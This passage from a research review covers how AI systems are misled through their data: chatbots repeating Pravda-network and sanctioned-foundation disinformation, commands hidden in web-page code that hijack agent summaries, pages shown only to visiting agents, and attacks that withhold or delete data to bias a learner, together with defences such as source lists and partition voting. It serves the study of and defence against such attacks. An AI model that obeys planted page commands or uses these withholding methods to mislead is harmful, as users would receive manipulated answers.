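The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was targeting chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

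Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those did so to support a false claim. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure details that only Pravda sites had published. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the Pravda citations, and the obscure ones produced the other 20. The team concluded that the chatbots had cited Pravda because nothing better was available.

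In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 audit for the think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group and is under EU and US sanctions. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose.

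| Audit | Systems | Test material | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 chatbots | False claims from Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots | 13 questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 5 models | 50 claims from the Foundation | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |

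Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The last charge is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claims, 48.2% identified them as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard may still have sorted individual answers wrongly, but nobody can check that without the answers and the coding rules.

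The choice of questions does not fully explain the gap either. NewsGuard's five questions account for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 failures had come from those answers, their failure rate would be only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the chatbots tested, NewsGuard's remaining questions, how the answers were coded or the date. The 5% is also less reliable than a rate based on 416 answers would usually be, because each question accounts for 32 of them. One more question that fooled every chatbot every time would have more than doubled the number of failures.

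The Demos figure is not conclusive, because its definition of failure is broader and some of the models tested were small or old. OpenAI replied that the model tested had been retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). A further 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

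Whether the cause is grooming or data voids matters little for Manheim's category, because both can apply at once. Someone may publish a false page to influence chatbots, and a chatbot may then pick it because little else covers the subject. The experiment with 56 invented claims combined the two by design. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their evidence does count against the stronger claim that sheer volume has made chatbots repeat Pravda's stories on well-covered subjects.

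### False evidence and hidden instructions

A planted page can also contain commands. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a comment in a page's code, invisible to human visitors, with an instruction for an agent to summarise the page as a five-star review of a product. An opponent could instead fill the page with fake five-star reviews, which are false evidence and belong in mode 4. The hidden comment works only if the agent obeys it, so it is closer to mode 5, like the planted "constitution" that Shapira and colleagues described.

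The survey sorts attacks on agents into six categories by the part of the agent they target, and Manheim's definition covers attacks from more than one category. It includes fabricated statements placed in the sources an agent searches, which the survey lists under memory and learning. It also includes fake identities that sway a group decision (the Sybil attacks of Model 4.2), which the survey lists in a category it describes as more theoretical. Hidden commands fall outside the definition. Slanted wording, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution", is a borderline case because it can mislead without stating anything clearly false.

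In one study that Franklin and colleagues cite, commands hidden in the code of 280 web pages altered between 15% and 29% of summaries, depending on the model. In another, commands in web content partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the agents completed the opponent's whole task much less often. These rates measure how often systems followed commands, so they are not comparable with the 31% for planted claims. Some sites can also recognise a visiting agent and show it a different page from the one people see. That page can contain false facts as easily as commands, and a person who follows the agent's citation would find nothing wrong.

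### Defences

A developer can remove invisible text from a page or build an agent that takes orders only from its user, but these steps protect only against planted commands. They would not have affected the invented claims about red aircraft, which appeared as ordinary, visible text. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions. This can stop a harmful action whether a command or a false belief prompted it, but it doesn't protect a user who only wants an answer from getting a false one.

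Restricting sources can stop both if the developer knows which sources are bad. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its training data, and a search tool could use a similar list. Such lists miss new sites and copies. In the Demos audit, models cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links. Trusting only older domains would have stopped the planted pages on new sites, but not the group that succeeded most often.

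Provenance records, which state who published something and when, help only if someone can verify them. The planted news stories about the airshow and other events carried an author, a date and a place, all easy to make up. Such details also do not seem to make a page more likely to be retrieved. In a separate test with ChatGPT, Guerra and colleagues found that pages with clear provenance had slightly lower odds of retrieval than comparable pages without it, while accurate technical terms more than doubled the odds. A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake, but it would prove only who published a claim, not whether it is true.

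Comparing sources can expose false facts, but only if the sources are independent. Miller describes the Foundation's network as one source made to look like many, so a chatbot that counted links would find its claims well supported. The chatbot would have to trace each report to its origin. In a data void there may be nothing to compare, and the most useful response is to tell the user so. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass warnings about data voids to chatbots and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. A stricter chatbot could refuse to repeat any claim it finds on only one page. That would have blocked all 56 invented claims, but it would also block true reports in the first hours of a news event, and planted pages did best on recent news.

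## True data withheld or selected

In input filtering, Manheim's Model 4.3, an opponent misleads a learner by hiding true evidence so that the rest is unrepresentative. Examples include traders using dark pools and sellers discouraging unhappy customers from posting reviews. In Remark 10, Manheim adds that where nobody can generate arbitrary false data, "selective filtering can have similar effects".

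The effects can in fact be identical. Suppose a product has 60 five-star reviews and 40 one-star reviews:

| | Five-star | One-star | Five-star share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true reviews | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3.40 |
| Seller adds 40 false five-star reviews | 100 | 40 | 71.4% | 3.86 |
| Seller hides 16 one-star reviews | 60 | 24 | 71.4% | 3.86 |

A site could expose the false reviews by checking whether each reviewer had bought the product. The same check would not reveal that the seller had hidden 16 reviews, because the remaining 84 are all genuine. To detect that, the site would need information beyond the visible reviews, such as how many reviews customers had submitted.

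Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, use a general method for this kind of hiding, called rejection sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the true frequency of records of type $x$, and $q(x)$ the frequency the opponent wants the victim to see. The opponent reveals each record with probability

$$\frac{q(x)/p(x)}{\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the review example, the ratio $q/p$ is 1.19 for five-star reviews and 0.714 for one-star reviews. The seller reveals every five-star review and 0.714/1.19, or 60%, of the one-star reviews, which leaves 24 of them visible. The share of all records that stays visible is $1/\Lambda$, here 84%. Unlike spoofing, filtering cannot create a type of record that never occurred, and it has to hide many records to cause a large distortion. To make one type look ten times as common as it is, an opponent has to hide at least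 90% of the records.

The same paper gives a practical example of Remark 10. Some sensors sign each record cryptographically, so a company relaying the records cannot alter or invent one without detection, but it can still leave some out. If the sensors also numbered their records, the victim would notice the gaps but would not know what the missing records contained.

### Early experiments

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an opponent could make a model misclassify one chosen item by deleting at most $\sqrt{n}$ of its $n$ training examples. In one test, the opponent could delete 20 of 400 training images of two handwritten digits. An opponent who knew the learning method tried many sets of deletions on a copy of the model and kept the most effective. The attack succeeded every time against a small neural network.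 Success rates for other learners and datasets were mostly between 80% and 100%, with a low of 58% for a simple classifier on artificial data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

The opponent succeeded much less often when it did not know the learning method. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it deleted the images that most resembled the target but did not have the wrong label it wanted the target to receive. This succeeded against three standard networks in only 14% to 25% of cases.

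The team's theorem explains why a good learner can be vulnerable. Suppose the target is a photograph of a cat, and similar photographs in the training set include both cats and dogs. The opponent deletes all the similar cats. The remaining data now look like a fair sample from a world where every photograph of this kind shows a dog. A learner that performs well in any world will perform well in that one, so it will label most of these dogs correctly and will probably label the target a dog too. The extra error is at most the share of all photographs that are cats of this kind, which can be tiny. The theorem does not guarantee that the target changes label, because it covers accuracy on the dogs and the learner has seen no cats of this kind. It also does not show that $\sqrt{n}$ deletions are enough, so both claims rest on the experiments.

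An opponent who deletes examples from a dataset that the victim already holds has some control over the victim's system, so deletion is closer to Manheim's mode 5. A source that refuses to disclose data needs no such control. The trained model may be the same either way, but a developer can prevent deletions, though not refusals, by securing its files.

The opponent in Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting the Data Gap*, fits mode 4 better because it supplies the data. It sees a complete table and blanks some entries in one column before passing the table on, so that an analyst will conclude that the column has no statistically significant effect. In data on Californian housing, for example, the opponent hid some of the figures for median income, which strongly predicts house prices.

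Analysts may drop incomplete rows, fill gaps with the column's average, or predict the missing values from other columns. When the opponent knew which method the analyst used, the attack worked on all four real datasets tested. It usually hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the column's values, though one version of the housing attack hid 40.2%. Hiding the same share at random never worked. Attacks designed for one method sometimes failed against another. A more elaborate method of filling gaps resisted best but still failed on two datasets.

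These early results come from small datasets and mostly simple models. They do not show how much a source would have to withhold to mislead a large language model. Such a model often learns the same fact from many sources, so withholding one account may have little effect if others have published theirs.

### Why the visible data are not enough

A victim might hope to work out from the remaining data why some are missing. In general this is impossible. Suppose a table of 100 ratings arrives with 16 blanks, 60 fives and 24 ones. If the blanks are accidental, the best estimate of the true average is 3.86. If the seller blanked 16 one-star ratings, the true average is 3.40. If a rival blanked 16 five-star ratings, it is 4.04. All three histories produce the same table, so no analysis of the table alone can tell them apart. In general,

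$$P(x) = P(x \mid \text{seen})\,P(\text{seen}) + P(x \mid \text{hidden})\,P(\text{hidden})$$

The table gives every term on the right except $P(x \mid \text{hidden})$. The analyst can still tell that the average lies between 3.40 and 4.04, but could not if the 16 rows had been removed entirely.

Statisticians therefore have to make an assumption about why data are missing. Koyuncu and colleagues cite a handbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that the visible data fully explain which entries are missing. An opponent who hides entries because of their values violates that assumption. The team also tried two defences that score each row against a clean sample and discard the worst. One restored the significance of income in the housing data after discarding 30% of the rows. The other failed on wine data even after discarding half. Both methods look for harmful rows,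 but the harm here comes from missing data.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Filtering can also happen when nobody intends to deceive. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of thousands of news and misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Site owners use this file to list what crawlers should not visit. In May 2025, 60.0% of reputable sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

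About 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sites with a robots.txt file, but they would make up about 24% of the sites left to GPTBot if it obeyed these files. This rough calculation counts sites rather than articles, and the sample is not representative of the web. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, and developers can license articles from publishers that block their crawlers.

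The contrast is less clear for sites that enforce a block by refusing to send pages to a crawler. About a quarter of each group refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites). The study did not examine any model's training data, so it shows a difference in access but not an effect on what models learn. Many reputable sites also block the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, which could create data voids for chatbots even on subjects that newspapers cover well.

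Publishers may only want payment or control over their work, while Model 4.3 describes hiding evidence "to systematically alter the distribution of events seen", which suggests a different purpose. But Manheim's broader definition of a multi-agent failure does not require malice, and a learner that treats the accessible web as a fair sample makes the same mistake whatever the publishers' reasons.

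### Benchmark results that stay private

Companies that sell AI models have a clearer reason to filter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, the ranking based on visitors' votes, let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Checks for forged votes would not help, because the votes are genuine.

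The advantage comes partly from chance. A model's score depends on which questions and voters it gets, so the best of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. Among ten equally good models with independent errors, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

Readers cannot correct for this if they do not know how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. They use 27 as a reference point because Meta privately tested that many variants of Llama 4 before one release. Ordinarily, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. If the winner was the best of 27 variants and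 nothing is known about how alike they were, a safe threshold is 2.90. Similar variants provide fewer independent chances of a lucky result, and in Yang and Chen's scenarios the 27 count as 5 to 19 independent tries.

They applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three passed even the ordinary test, and one of those would lose its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. Most of the leads are therefore too small to mean much even if the developer hid nothing, and hidden selection matters for only a few.

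### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sceptical buyers can defeat this kind of hiding. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can prove its product's quality but cannot lie about it. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s gain by disclosing. The average among silent sellers then drops to 2, so sellers of 3s disclose. It drops again to 1.5, and sellers of 2s disclose. Only sellers of 1s gain nothing by disclosing, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is a 1.

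The argument assumes that disclosure is free. If proof costs the equivalent of 0.6 quality points, the process can stop early. When sellers of 1s and 2s both stay silent, buyers expect 1.5, so a seller of a 2 would do worse by disclosing and keeping only 1.4. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that whenever such partial disclosure is a possible equilibrium in its model, full disclosure fails a standard test for ruling out implausible equilibria.

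Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and which way the seller would like to mislead them. Leaderboard readers can partly meet these conditions by asking how many variants a company tested and distrusting any company that refuses to answer. A language model in training usually cannot, because its data doesn't show which articles a crawler failed to collect. Assuming that withheld information is unfavorable would also be wrong for news sites, since reputable ones are more likely to block crawlers.

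A classifier's designers can partly guard against withheld data when they know which data to expect. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, consider a college that accepts scores from either of two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and hide the worse result. The college cannot reject everyone with a missing score, because some honest applicants took only one test. But if it accepts applicants who report only a high ACT score, anyone with a high ACT score and a low SAT score can get in by withholding the SAT score.

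The team's solution is to design classifiers for which hiding information never helps an applicant. If $x'$ is an application $x$ with some information removed, the classifier must satisfy $f(x) \geq f(x')$, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. One way to do this is to convert each piece of information into a positive number and give it a non-negative weight, so that reporting it can never lower the applicant's total. Some honest applicants are worse off under this approach. In the paper's example, the most accurate rule of this kind rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well. The method also assumes that the past data used for training is complete and truthful, so it protects decisions about new cases but not the training data in Manheim's definition.

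### Separate models and a vote

Training data can have a guarantee too, if few examples are missing. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of $k$ groups, based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or deleting one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

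Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 32 votes for cat, 17 for dog and one for horse. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 15 by at most two, by moving from cat to dog. After seven changes the count is at worst 25 to 24, and cat still wins. An eighth could reverse the result. The general condition for withstanding $r$ changes is

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2r + 1$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the top two answers. The guarantee covers false examples and missing ones equally. If the developer's data lack up to seven examples that an opponent withheld, models trained on the complete data would have given the same answer.

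Splitting the data among many models lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 50 models guaranteed at least half of the test answers against nine changes to the training data, but their vote was only 70.16% accurate. Using 250 models reduced accuracy to 55.65% and the guarantee to five changes, since weaker models agree less often. Barash and colleagues' rule would allow an opponent to delete 223 of the 50,000 images. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, 3,000 models were 93.36% accurate and guaranteed half of the test answers against 509 changes, more than the 244 deletions the same rule would allow.

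Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models that choose software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a small model. In the median test case, an opponent would have to change at least 249 examples to switch the vote to a different valid tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so all 500 copies could share a falsehood or a gap from pretraining.

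Better voting rules may not improve these guarantees much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, no defence using $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ corrupted ones. If the conjecture is true, partition and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the separate models learn as efficiently as possible. A developer would still have to estimate how many examples are missing. When hundreds of publishers withdraw whole archives, that number could far exceed what any of these guarantees cover.
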